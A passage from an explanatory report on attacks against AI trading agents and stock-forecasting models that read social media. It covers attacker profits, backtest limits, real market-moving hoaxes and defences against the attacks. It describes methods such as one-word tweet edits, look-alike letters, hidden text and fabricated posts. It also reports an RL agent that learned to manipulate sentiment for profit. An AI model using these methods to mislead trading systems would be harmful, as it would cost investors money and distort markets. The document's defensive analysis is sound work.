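The attacker doesn't automatically gain from these losses. In the $12,000 example, the investor loses $22 on the eleventh stock because its price was going to fall anyway. The seller, who was probably unconnected to the attacker, avoided that loss. To profit, the attacker must have money in the market and either trade with the victim at a favourable price or benefit when the victim's orders move the price. A backtest on historical prices can't measure the second source of profit, because the victim's orders never change those prices.

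Wang and Saxena therefore estimate the attacker's profit with a formula instead of measuring it. They use Kyle's lambda (*λ*), which measures how far the price moves for each unit of buying or selling. If *λ* is the proportional price change per dollar traded and *Q* is the size of the order in dollars, then

price change = *λQ*

extra cost to the buyer ≈ ½*λQ*²

The cost includes the factor of one half because the price rises gradually as the order goes through. For a thinly traded stock, Wang and Saxena suggest a *λ* of about 10⁻⁷. A $16,000 order would then raise the price by 0.16% and cost the buyer about $13 extra, within their estimate of $5 to $20. The cost would be lower for the large and mid-sized companies in their backtest.

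The researchers estimate that someone who traded ahead of the victims could make about $10 per agent, or about $10,000 from 1,000 agents, while a post costs less than one cent to write. But their assumed attacker has no capital or broker account, so the profit would have to go to someone who has both. The researchers don't know how many agents read the same posts or how many would be needed to make an attack worthwhile.

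The estimate is also hard to scale up. If 1,000 agents each bought $16,000 of the same thinly traded stock at once, the formula would predict a price rise of 160%, but other investors would start selling long before the price rose that far. As Wang and Saxena suggest, profits could grow faster than the number of victims when the victims' orders arrive together, but a formula for one small order isn't enough to estimate how much faster.

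Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, studied the attacker's side in a simulated market. The main agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and repeating those that earned a higher reward. It could trade and use a language model to post on a social-media feed that other simulated traders read. It learned to increase its reward and profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts.

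Byrd's attacker has its own trading account, and the other traders' responses can affect the price, which a historical backtest doesn't capture. The experiment shows that a trading program can discover this form of manipulation by pursuing a reward. But the profit depends on how the simulated traders respond to posts, so it can't be used to estimate what a similar agent would earn in a real market, where investors may ignore the posts or bet against them.

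Sua and colleagues propose combining this kind of learning attacker with their own trading systems. The attacker's reward would increase when the victim earns less than it would have with clean data, and would also include the shifts in the agents' forecasts. An attacker trained this way would learn to cause losses, but not necessarily to make a profit. It might choose a heavily traded stock in which the victim could lose a lot, even though the victim's orders would barely move the price.

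### What backtests leave out

Because a backtest omits price impact, it can overstate or understate the victim's result. Suppose many agents believe a false report and buy the same stock. Their orders raise the price, so they pay more than the historical price. If the price drops back after the company denies the report, they lose money, but the backtest misses this loss because the historical price never moved.

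Other traders could make the price movement larger or smaller. Wang and Saxena describe how trend-following programs might trade in the same direction, and how a sudden fall might trigger stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Traders who recognised the post as false would trade against the movement and push the price back. Wang and Saxena's simulation has one agent and includes none of these reactions, so it can't show whether a false post would cause a wider market fall.

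*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) uses a more realistic backtest that accounts for some of the missing costs. It includes commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the cost of borrowing shares to bet on a fall. It also includes a price impact that grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. These costs make the victim's trades more expensive, but the backtest still doesn't simulate how other traders would respond to a false post.

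Chance is a larger problem in short tests. For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of *S*, the number of standard errors by which its average return exceeds zero after *Y* years is roughly

*S* × √*Y*

A ratio of 0.5 would take 16 years of data to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. To reach it in two months, the ratio would have to be about 4.9. Gencay similarly concludes that confirming a moderate advantage can take decades of data unless the strategy makes many independent bets. Comparing attacked and clean runs on the same prices removes some of the market's randomness, but a few changed trades can still determine the result.

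Researchers can also mistake luck for a real effect when they run many tests and report the most extreme one. Gencay corrects for this with the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's result with the best result that chance alone would produce. For *N* independent trials with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected best result is approximately

*σ* × [ (1 − *γ*) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*)) ]

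Here *γ* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For 100 trials, the result is about 2.5*σ*. The same applies to the worst loss. If 100 attacks had no effect on average but each randomly changed the return with a standard deviation of two points, the worst attack would still be expected to lower it by about five points. An "up to" figure should therefore be reported with the average and the number of trials.

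Gencay applied these checks to strategies that language models had devised for 453 American stocks and 39 exchange-traded funds. None of the strategies passed, although simple buy-and-hold benchmarks did. His agents invented trading rules instead of reading social media, so the result doesn't show that the attacked systems were worthless, but it suggests caution about their profits before the attack. If a system beat buy-and-hold by luck, the investor couldn't have counted on that advantage even without an attack.

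Statistical checks also can't detect when a backtest accidentally uses future information. Gencay deliberately built a strategy that used future prices, and it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every check for luck. Language models create a similar risk because their training data may include the period of the backtest. Sua and colleagues gave their agents only the information available on each day in November 2021, but GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024 and may have been trained on data showing what happened to Apple's shares. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by using prices and news from early 2026, after the training data for both of their models ended.

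## Evidence from real markets

Several false reports have coincided with sudden price moves, and the timing of those moves gives some idea of who was trading and why.

### The hijacked Associated Press account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a major news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) gives the time of the tweet as 1:07:50 pm New York time.

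In 2013, hackers used the AP's Twitter account, which had nearly two million followers, to post a false report of explosions at the White House. Share prices plunged for three minutes, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to a Reuters story in Business Insurance (*Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, a narrower index, fell by 0.98%. AP issued a correction at 1:12 pm (The Washington Times, 2013). Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets (ABC News, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013).

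Accounts differ on how long the fall lasted. Newsday (2013) reported that the S&P 500 dropped 14 points to 1,563.03 and recovered, all in about five seconds. Xie and colleagues write that the $136 billion disappeared in 60 seconds. The shorter times may describe only the steepest part of the fall, but five seconds for both the fall and the recovery is hard to reconcile with the three minutes Reuters reported. The accounts differ less on the size of the fall, since 14 points was about 0.9% of the index.

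The $136.5 billion figure is the fall in share prices multiplied by the number of shares in the index. Most of those shares didn't change hands, so the figure doesn't measure what investors lost. People who sold near the bottom lost money to those who bought from them.

### The part played by automated trading

Some trading programs could have read the tweet. Gandel describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that scored the sentiment of words in news articles and added up the scores for trading programs. StreamBase, a software company, had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009. The false tweet also appeared on Bloomberg's terminals, which many professional traders use.

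The timing suggests computers didn't start the fall. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that the first high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second) reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most such programs respond to new data within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought people made the first trades and programs trained to follow the market then joined the selling. The tweet may have led some of those programs to sell sooner than usual.

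He also estimated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. When fewer traders are willing to buy, each sale lowers the price further, which means a higher *λ* in the price-impact formula from the previous section. Even a program that doesn't read the news can contribute to this by withdrawing its offers to buy.

Hunsader's explanation is one analyst's interpretation, but it is more specific than most of what officials said at the time. Bart Chilton, a member of the American derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), thought high-frequency traders had probably made money on both the fall and the recovery, but he gave no data to support this in *Meltdown Moments* (2013). The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, said the episode showed the need to look at regulating automated trading, according to Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter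 hack attack, US regulator says* (2013).

### The false tariff pause of April 2025

On 7 April 2025, posts on X falsely claimed that President Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China, and attributed the news to his economic adviser Kevin Hassett. The earliest post Euronews (2025) found came from an account with about 800 followers, roughly two hours after an interview with Hassett. Larger accounts soon repeated it, including one called "Walter Bloomberg", which has no connection with Bloomberg News.

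The timeline below combines four accounts of that morning: Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, Michigan Public (2025), Newser's *How an Errant Headline Caused Markets to Surge* and WTTW News' *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025). All times are New York time.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:08 am | The S&P 500 begins a ten-minute rise | Wealth Professional |
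| About 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange | Michigan Public |
| About 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg" posts the claim to more than 850,000 followers | Michigan Public |
| 10:15 | The business channel CNBC reads out the claim and shows it on screen | Newser |
| 10:18 | The index has gained $2.4 trillion in value | Wealth Professional |
| 10:19 | Reuters sends out an alert, citing CNBC | WTTW News |
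| 10:41 | The index has lost $2.5 trillion after a White House denial | Wealth Professional |
| 12:28 pm | Reuters formally withdraws its alert | WTTW News |

The index finished the day down only 0.2%. Fortune (2025) puts the jump at over 7%, while Wealth Professional reports that the index opened down 4.7% and then rose 3.4%. The two may be measuring from different points, since a move from 4.7% below the previous close to 3.4% above it would be a swing of about eight percentage points.

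The market had already been climbing for about five minutes when the best-known post appeared, and the Reuters alert came a minute after the ten-minute gain had ended, so neither can have started the rise. Smaller accounts may have started it, or prices may have begun to recover for some other reason, since the market was very volatile that morning.

The price rise also helped the claim spread. CNBC's presenters were trying to explain the surge when they read out the claim, and Reuters then cited CNBC. By 10:19, a trading program could have found the same report on X, CNBC and Reuters, although all three versions apparently came from the same posts. This would have misled a system that treats agreement between sources as confirmation.

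A filter that ignored small accounts would have excluded the earliest known post but not the "Walter Bloomberg" version. A filter that ignored accounts without X's blue verification badge would have excluded neither, because Euronews found that both accounts had one.

Newser cites an NBC report that trading software probably picked up the claim. This is a reasonable guess because many investors use such software, but the cheering on the exchange floor shows that people reacted too.

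### Two cases from 2026

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, US energy secretary Chris Wright incorrectly stated on X that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. The post was deleted within minutes, and an Energy Department spokesperson told AFP that staff had put the wrong caption on a video clip (Al-Monitor, 2026).

West Texas Intermediate, the main American oil price, fell by as much as 19% that day. A fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million in market value in ten minutes (Roytburg, *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, 2026). At 1:40 pm, oil cost about $81 a barrel, 14% below the previous day's settlement price (Argus Media, *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower*, 2026).

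The post probably caused only part of the fall in prices. Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) reported that prices were already falling when the post appeared. They also recovered little after the White House denied the claim. World Oil's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026) reported that oil settled just above $83, still down 12%. If the post had caused the whole fall, the denial should have reversed most of it.

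Although the case involved oil and was a mistake rather than an attack, it is relevant to stock forecasters because the post came from a cabinet member's real account. Even a system that accepted only official sources would have collected it.

The second case affected a single company, the carmaker Lucid. On 14 July 2026, a blog about electric vehicles reported that Lucid was considering bankruptcy or a sale that would take it off the stock market. Lucid's shares fell from $5.51 to a low of $2.46 and ended regular trading at $4.64, according to Stumpf, in *'Completely False': Lucid Denies Report That It's Weighing Bankruptcy After Shares Crash*. The fall of about 55% took roughly an hour and triggered two automatic trading halts. Popa (2026), in *Lucid shares plunged 40% on a bankruptcy rumour from an EV blog*, gives a smaller fall in the headline but nearly the same closing price, $4.62.

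A holder who sold 1,000 shares at the low would have received $2,460 for shares that were worth $4,640 by the close, a kind of loss that backtests of simulated attacks do not measure.

Lucid called the report "completely false", but the case isn't a proven hoax. The blog cited two unnamed sources, and Lucid confirmed hiring the consulting firm named in the report, saying it did so only to improve its operations. The company was already in trouble, with its shares down more than half since January. Investors could reasonably have sold when they read the report and stayed cautious after the denial, which may be why the price didn't fully recover.

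### False news and adversarial examples

None of these cases involved the kind of small change that Xie and colleagues made to tweets. The researchers themselves say the AP hack wasn't an adversarial attack. The AP tweet was false news in plain English, so a program that sold stocks in response could have interpreted it correctly.

The incidents are closer to the fabricated posts in Wang and Saxena's tests, although the attacker in those tests has only a public account and the AP hackers took over a trusted one. The tariff claim fits better, because it spread from a small account and didn't alter anyone else's text. A program would process the claim the same way whether its author misheard the interview or invented the story.

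A model like StockNet would have ignored the AP tweet because it contained no ticker symbol. A system that makes one decision a day would also have seen the correction along with the false report, unless it collected its data in the few minutes between them. The tests on trading agents didn't include contradicting news, so they may overstate the effect of hoaxes that are quickly denied. The tests are a better guide to false claims about small companies, where a denial may take hours.

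### Why a price move isn't proof

Prices can move after a false post even if no model misread it. People may have traded on the post, or programs may have reacted to the price change without processing the text. Other news may also have arrived at the same time, as it did in the oil market.

Economists deal with part of this problem by calculating a stock's abnormal return, the part of its price change that the wider market doesn't explain:

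abnormal return = *r* − (*α* + *βr*ₘ)

Here *r* is the stock's return, *r*ₘ is the market's return over the same period, *α* is the stock's usual return when the market is flat, and *β* measures how strongly the stock usually moves with the market. Suppose *α* is zero, *β* is 2 and the market falls by 0.5%. The stock would normally fall by 1%, so if it falls by 16%, its abnormal return is −15%.

This calculation can help with a company like Lucid, whose fall was far too large to be an ordinary market movement. It doesn't work for the AP or tariff reports, because they moved the whole market and left nothing unaffected for comparison. Even for a single company, it can only show that the price changed around the time of the report, not who traded or why.

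To show that a post fooled a particular model, an investigator would need records of the text the model read, its forecasts before and after the post, and the order that followed. Ideally, the investigator would also run the model again without the post, as researchers do in simulations. Price charts don't contain these records, and trading firms have little reason to publish them.

### Who trades on social-media text

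Professional traders have had the tools to trade on tweets since at least 2009, but it is unclear how many use them. According to Gandel, the Harvard professor Chris Malloy estimated in 2012 that nearly a third of high-frequency trading firms were evaluating whether to add sources such as news articles to their trading data.

Private investors can now use trading agents too. In 2026, Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, began a trial that lets customers connect other companies' agents to their accounts. Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. Robinhood's service uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an agent call tools published by third parties. Some American lawmakers have begun to ask how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, will supervise these agents.

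An agent connected to a broker may or may not read social media, depending on the tools and data its owner chooses. One customer's agent might use only prices and financial statements, while another's might search X before every trade. Without figures on how common each arrangement is, nobody can estimate how much money agents would trade in response to a false post.

Wang and Saxena argue that agents make hoaxes more dangerous because no person checks the trade. In their comparison, a supervised trading desk had three minutes to identify the AP tweet as false, but an agent decides in milliseconds. The 2013 case is weak support for this argument because people probably made the first trades that day, and their judgement didn't prevent the fall. Agents built on language models also usually take longer than milliseconds, and Wang and Saxena note that designs with several model calls can take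 minutes per decision. A stronger reason for concern is that an agent can act at any hour on posts about obscure companies that no human trader is watching.

### Deliberate deception and the law

A federal grand jury in San Francisco indicted James Alan Craig, a Scottish man, for securities fraud, alleging that he manipulated share prices with false tweets about publicly traded companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scottish Citizen Indicted for Twitter-Based Stock Manipulation Scheme* puts the resulting losses at more than $1 million. The indictment shows that American prosecutors treat false tweets about a company as ordinary securities fraud, though it is not a conviction.

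In the AP case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, with a hacking conspiracy that included the false White House tweet. The group had claimed responsibility on the day of the tweet. Its aims were political, so the hackers may not have tried to profit from the fall in prices.

According to Wang and Saxena, regulators apply existing market-manipulation rules to social media. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers spreading false or misleading information online that is likely to give a misleading signal about a share's price. It applies if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading, so an honest mistake is not automatically manipulation, though a careless one could be.

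A fabricated report of an executive's arrest easily fits these rules. The one-word attack is a harder case, because Xie and colleagues designed their copied tweets to avoid stating anything false. A prosecutor might have to argue that a change that barely altered a tweet's meaning was deceptive because it was intended to affect a trading program, even if it would not have misled any human reader.

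## Defences

A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against another. Removing near-copies of tweets, for example, should stop a one-word change but not a fabricated post, which isn't a copy. Measured results are scarce. Lu and Zhang tested three defences on systems that forecast news events, Nehemya and colleagues tested detectors and retraining on models that read only prices, and Wang and Saxena measured how well a central aggregator protects a trading agent. Xie and colleagues leave defences against their one-word attack to future work. Most of the other defences below are proposals or standard methods from other kinds of software.

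### Removing near-copies

An adversarial quote tweet works by entering the model's input alongside the original. A duplicate filter compares each new post with earlier ones and keeps one post from every group of near-copies. A common measure of similarity is the number of words that two posts share, divided by the number of different words in the two posts together. If a post has *n* different words and an attacker replaces one of them, the similarity is

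(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

The BHP tweet has 16 words, so the copy with "exercised" scores 15/17, or 0.88. A filter that removes everything above 0.8 would catch it, but would miss a copy of a five-word tweet with one word replaced, which scores only 0.67.

Lowering the threshold would catch the short copy but also remove more genuine posts. "Profit rises 5%" and "Profit falls 5%" differ by one word but mean opposite things. A correction often repeats the original post with one figure changed, so the filter could discard the correction and keep the error. The simplest rule is to keep the oldest post in each group. If the filter kept the altered copy instead, that copy would replace the original, as in the more effective manipulation attack.

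### Undoing disguised text

A program can convert look-alike letters back to ordinary ones. Standard Unicode normalisation converts variants such as extra-wide letters, but it leaves a Cyrillic A alone because that is a real letter in another alphabet. The program therefore also needs a table of look-alikes. Applying the table to every word would garble genuine Russian or Greek. Converting only words that mix alphabets is safer, but it misses words made entirely of look-alikes.

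If the conversion restores a headline exactly, the system will match it to a company as well as before the attack. For FinBERT in the study by Rizvani and colleagues, that would mean matching 90.0% of headlines instead of 0.9%.

To remove hidden text, a program has to work out what a browser would display and discard the rest. Deleting the parts of a page marked as hidden is quick, but an attacker can also hide words by shrinking them to zero size. The altered fonts that Xiong, Zhu and colleagues studied are harder to counter, because the letters are visible but the font gives them the wrong shapes. A defender would have to read the text from an image of the page, which is slower.

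An operator can't rely on falling profits to reveal an attack. When Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines on a single day of their 14-month backtest, the total return fell by only about 3.5% on average, and the system still made money.

### Limiting the weight of one post

Suppose a system gives 20 genuine, neutral posts about a company a score of 0 each. An attacker then adds posts that each score −1. The table compares the mean of all the scores with the median, the middle score.

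| Attacker's posts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 19 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 21 | −0.51 | −1 |

False posts do not affect the median until they equal the genuine ones in number. One more false post then moves it all the way to the attacker's score. The mean never jumps like this, but every false post moves it.

The median also works less well when genuine opinion is divided. If ten posts score +0.4 and ten score −0.2, the mean and median are both 0.1. Adding one post that scores −1 lowers the mean to 0.05 but the median to −0.2, because the middle score is now one of the negative ones. A trimmed mean avoids this problem by dropping a few of the highest and lowest scores before averaging. If the system drops two at each end, the same post lowers the result only from 0.1 to 0.08.

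StockNet combines vectors rather than scores and learns how much weight to give each tweet, so a designer could cap the weight of any one tweet. A cap can't limit a tweet's influence much on a day with few tweets, because with six tweets, for example, at least one must have a weight of a sixth or more.

All of these methods also discount genuine news. The first true report of a chief executive's arrest is a single negative post among many neutral ones, so taking the median would filter it out just as it would a false report.

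Lu and Zhang tested a version of the median in which their system made a separate forecast from each article, plus one from no articles, and used the middle forecast. With one false article, the share of forecasts that flipped fell from 56% to 18%, not far above the 12% to 13% that flipped by chance. With five, it fell only from 74% to 52%. The system typically combined about seven forecasts, so five false articles formed a majority. The method also improved forecasts on genuine news, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because these small models had tended to become too confident of "yes" as they read more articles.

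A trading agent may not benefit in the same way. In *Track or Follow?*, attacks succeeded more often when the model judged news items separately.

### Training on altered text

Adversarial training tries to make a model ignore small changes. During training, a program looks for the permitted change to each example that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. As a formula, it solves

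minimise over *θ* the average of [ maximum over *x*′ in *A*(*x*) of *L*( *f*_θ(*x*′), *y* ) ]

where *θ* is the model's parameters, *x* is an example with correct answer *y*, *A*(*x*) is the set of permitted altered versions, and *L* is the error.

A defence of StockNet against quote tweets needs a set of altered training inputs, *A*(*x*), made up of days with an altered copy of a tweet added, rather than days with an original tweet edited. The synonyms also need to be chosen carefully, because if training treats "Top Buy Stocks" and "Top unsettled Stocks" as equivalent, the model learns to ignore "Buy", which may have been a useful word.

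In *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (2019), Fuli Feng and colleagues used adversarial training to improve forecasts on ordinary data, not to defend against attacks. Their model took prices as input, not tweets. Prices contain a lot of random variation, so they made small changes to the model's internal features during training to stop it from relying on accidental details. A model trained this way might forecast better but still change its prediction when one word is altered, because it was never trained on altered text.

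Nehemya and colleagues trained a model to resist an attack on prices rather than posts. They retrained it on data in which 40% of the examples contained the attacker's price changes. Under attack, the share of samples for which the model forecast a rise fell from over 90% to about 70%. Half of the samples were real rises, so retraining removed roughly half of the attack's effect. But accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%, so the model also lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A tweet-based forecaster that starts at 55% to 60% accuracy has a much smaller advantage to lose.

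The researchers also tested two programs for detecting altered prices as a defence. One missed most of them, and the other caught more but raised many false alarms. Both got worse as the weeks passed, even though the researchers had trained them on the exact pattern the attacker used, which a real defender wouldn't know.

### Can a filter recognise a false report?

Security tools such as StruQ separate the owner's instructions to a language model from the other text it processes, so they can't stop a manipulated post that contains no instructions. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can reliably distinguish a false report from a true one of the same form using only the text.

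Suppose one post falsely reports an executive's arrest and another reports a real arrest in the same words. A filter that uses only the text must block both or neither. The same applies to large numbers of posts that are similar but not identical. If true and false reports have the same features, then

share of false reports blocked ≈ share of true reports of that kind blocked

Filtering out urgent wording or named sources wouldn't help, because genuine breaking news has these features too.

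The argument is correct for identical texts, but Wang and Saxena have only indirect evidence that real hoaxes resemble real news that closely. Their wording tests show that an agent responds to signs of credibility, but they don't show that true and false reports contain those signs equally often. Wang and Saxena don't report testing a filter on a mixture of real and false breaking news.

In one experiment, Lu and Zhang filtered articles by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Their false articles, which were machine-written, had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that blocked 5% of genuine articles also removed every false one.

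That filter detected machine-written text rather than false claims. When the researchers made the writing model choose its words more randomly, median perplexity rose to 5.8 and the filter caught only 31% of the false articles. The rest still flipped 67% of forecasts, compared with 74% without the filter. A text filter can therefore catch a careless attacker, but it would miss a false report that a person wrote and might block a true one that a company drafted with a language model. Social-media posts are also much shorter than these articles, so a filter has less text to measure.

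Wang and Saxena limit their claim to filters that judge one item by its text before anyone has checked it. Their claim does not cover systems that compare a post with other information, as GPT-4o did with the fake technical indicators.

### Checking the source

The simplest source check is a list of approved publishers. Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers in their collection. This cut the share of forecasts flipped by five false articles from 74% to 14%, about the rate expected by chance, without making forecasts from genuine news worse. But the check relied only on the publisher's name recorded in the data, and false articles carrying the names of approved publishers flipped 77% of forecasts.

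A list of trusted sources needs proof of identity, such as a digitally signed news feed. A signature proves only who sent a message, so it wouldn't have stopped the false posts from the real accounts of the AP and the American energy secretary.

Wang and Saxena propose a stricter rule for company news, under which an agent acts only on claims that the company has formally issued, such as those in a filing on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. A hoaxer can't easily imitate such a filing, and a company that lies in one risks prosecution. However, the agent would also ignore every true rumour and most investigative journalism. A company is unlikely to be the first to announce its own chief executive's arrest, so the agent would often be late to act on the news that moves prices most.

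Another proposal is to wait until independent sources agree. One attacker can run several accounts, and news organisations copy one another, as they did with the false tariff claim. A system would therefore have to trace each report to its origin and count reports with the same origin once.

Published trading agents don't seem to record where a news item came from or require a second source. Wang and Saxena surveyed 15 designs and found no paper that described doing either. A working system might have checks that its paper doesn't mention.

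Independent confirmation takes time. AP corrected the false White House tweet after about four minutes, but the tariff claim circulated for roughly half an hour before the White House denial took effect. Even without extra checks, TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision when Wang and Saxena timed its fastest configuration, so AP's correction might have come before it could trade on the hoax.

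Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how often such reports are true. Let *p* be the chance that a report is true, *g* the gain from trading on a true report at once, *g*′ the smaller gain from trading after a check, and *l* the loss from trading on a false one. If the check always exposes false reports, waiting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *l* > *p* × (*g* − *g*′)

Suppose an immediate trade gains 2% on a true report and loses 5% on a false one, while a delayed trade gains 0.5% on a true report and nothing on a false one. Waiting is better on average unless more than about 77% of such reports are true. An investor who trades once a day loses little by waiting a few minutes, but a fund that tries to trade before the first price reaction would lose almost all of its potential profit.

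### Limiting the size of the trade

A system can also act on a doubtful report but risk less money on it. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring stronger evidence for larger trades, so that no unconfirmed item can change the portfolio by more than a set fraction. They also suggest that the agent carry its doubts about each claim through to the size of the order. One simple way to do both is

largest permitted trade = *s* × *B*

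where *B* is the agent's buying power and *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well other evidence supports the claim.

In the backtest, bullish posts led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to hold about $16,000 of a stock. If an unconfirmed post had a score of 0.1, the agent could buy only $2,000 of the stock. A 10% fall would then cost $200 instead of $1,600. If the post were true and the stock rose by 10%, the investor would miss $1,400 of profit because of the limit.

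A trade limit would hardly change the attack success rate (ASR), because attacks could still turn "hold" into "buy". In Wang and Saxena's main test, 95.1% of successful attacks changed the action, and the rest changed only the number of shares. Evaluations of a trade limit should therefore measure the money at risk as well as the ASR.

The limit also has to cover the total effect of all unconfirmed posts. If it applied to each post separately, ten posts could lead the agent to spend the full $20,000. Ordinary code should enforce the limit, since a language model that treats a false report as true may also give it a high score. None of the 15 designs in Wang and Saxena's survey has fixed rules of this kind, although *Track or Follow?* describes a newer system that does.

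Wang and Saxena expect trading firms to adopt limits like these before other defences, because the limits require only one more model call and a change to the format of the agent's answer. They describe a sample program that combines a text filter, a score for supporting evidence and a trade limit, but report no results for it.

### Human review

A human reviewer can check a flagged post by telephoning the company, looking for other reports or deciding that the claim is absurd. But review is slow and expensive if it covers many posts. If a system processes 5,000 posts a day and flags 1% of them, a reviewer has 50 to check. At five minutes each, that takes more than four hours, and the last post may be hours old by the time it is checked.

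Reviewing only large trades prompted by unconfirmed news would take much less time than reviewing every trade. A broker could ask customers to approve such trades on their phones, but an agent would then miss opportunities while its owner was asleep.

People make mistakes too, as the AP and tariff cases showed. A human reviewer would also struggle with a one-word attack, because the altered tweet contains no news to verify. The system could help by showing the reviewer how the forecast changes when it leaves out each post in turn. If removing one odd copy of an old tweet changes the forecast from a fall to a rise, the reviewer has a good reason to stop the trade.

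### What platforms can do

Social-media platforms can make accounts harder to hijack by requiring a second proof of identity at login. They can limit how often new accounts post and look for groups of accounts that publish similar text at the same time. They can also suspend accounts, but this may come too late, as it did after the AP hack.

Bot detection works best against large campaigns, because a platform has very little to detect in a single altered or fabricated tweet from an ordinary-looking account. But if the forecaster uses a median, the attacker has to post in bulk. In the earlier example, the attacker would need at least 20 false posts to move the result, and 20 accounts making the same claim are much easier to spot than one.

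Platforms could also give trading firms more information about each post, such as the account's age and whether the author has deleted the post. A system that forecasts once a day could then discard deleted posts just before it runs. Account information is only a clue, though, because new accounts sometimes break real news and verified ones sometimes spread false claims.

### Judging a defence

A filter that blocks every post reduces the attack success rate (ASR) to zero but makes the system useless for trading on news. A fair comparison therefore measures the ASR of each defence at the same false-positive rate, the share of genuine news that the defence blocks.

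Suppose fabricated posts change 60% of an undefended agent's decisions, and the posts a filter misses are as persuasive as those it blocks. Filter A blocks 90% of fabricated posts and 20% of genuine ones. Filter B blocks 60% of fabricated posts and 1% of genuine ones.

| Filter | Genuine news blocked | False posts blocked | Remaining ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original setting | 20% | 90% | 6% |
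| B | 1% | 60% | 24% |
| A, adjusted to match B | 1% | 40% | 36% |

When both filters block 1% of genuine news, Filter B leaves a lower attack success rate (ASR) than Filter A. Filter A otherwise looks better only because it blocks so much genuine news. Wang and Saxena recommend publishing the full curve of remaining ASR against false-positive rate, so that readers can compare defences at any rate they choose.

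A filter with a low false-positive rate can still block the genuine news most likely to move prices. For example, if a system reads 1,000 genuine items a day and five are major surprises, a filter that blocks only those five has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Tests should therefore report a separate false-positive rate for true reports that resemble the attack, such as reports of real arrests and investigations.

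Wang and Saxena report an attack success rate of 9.5% and a false-positive rate of about 0% for the central aggregator. They measured the false-positive rate on ordinary news feeds with nothing added, so it doesn't cover true reports of dramatic events. The sample is also small. The aggregator agreed with the single agent on all eight stocks, but there would be a 5% chance of that even if the two disagreed 31% of the time.

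A test should also let the attacker adapt to the defence. Each of Lu and Zhang's three defences worked almost perfectly against one version of their attack but failed against another that took little more effort to produce.
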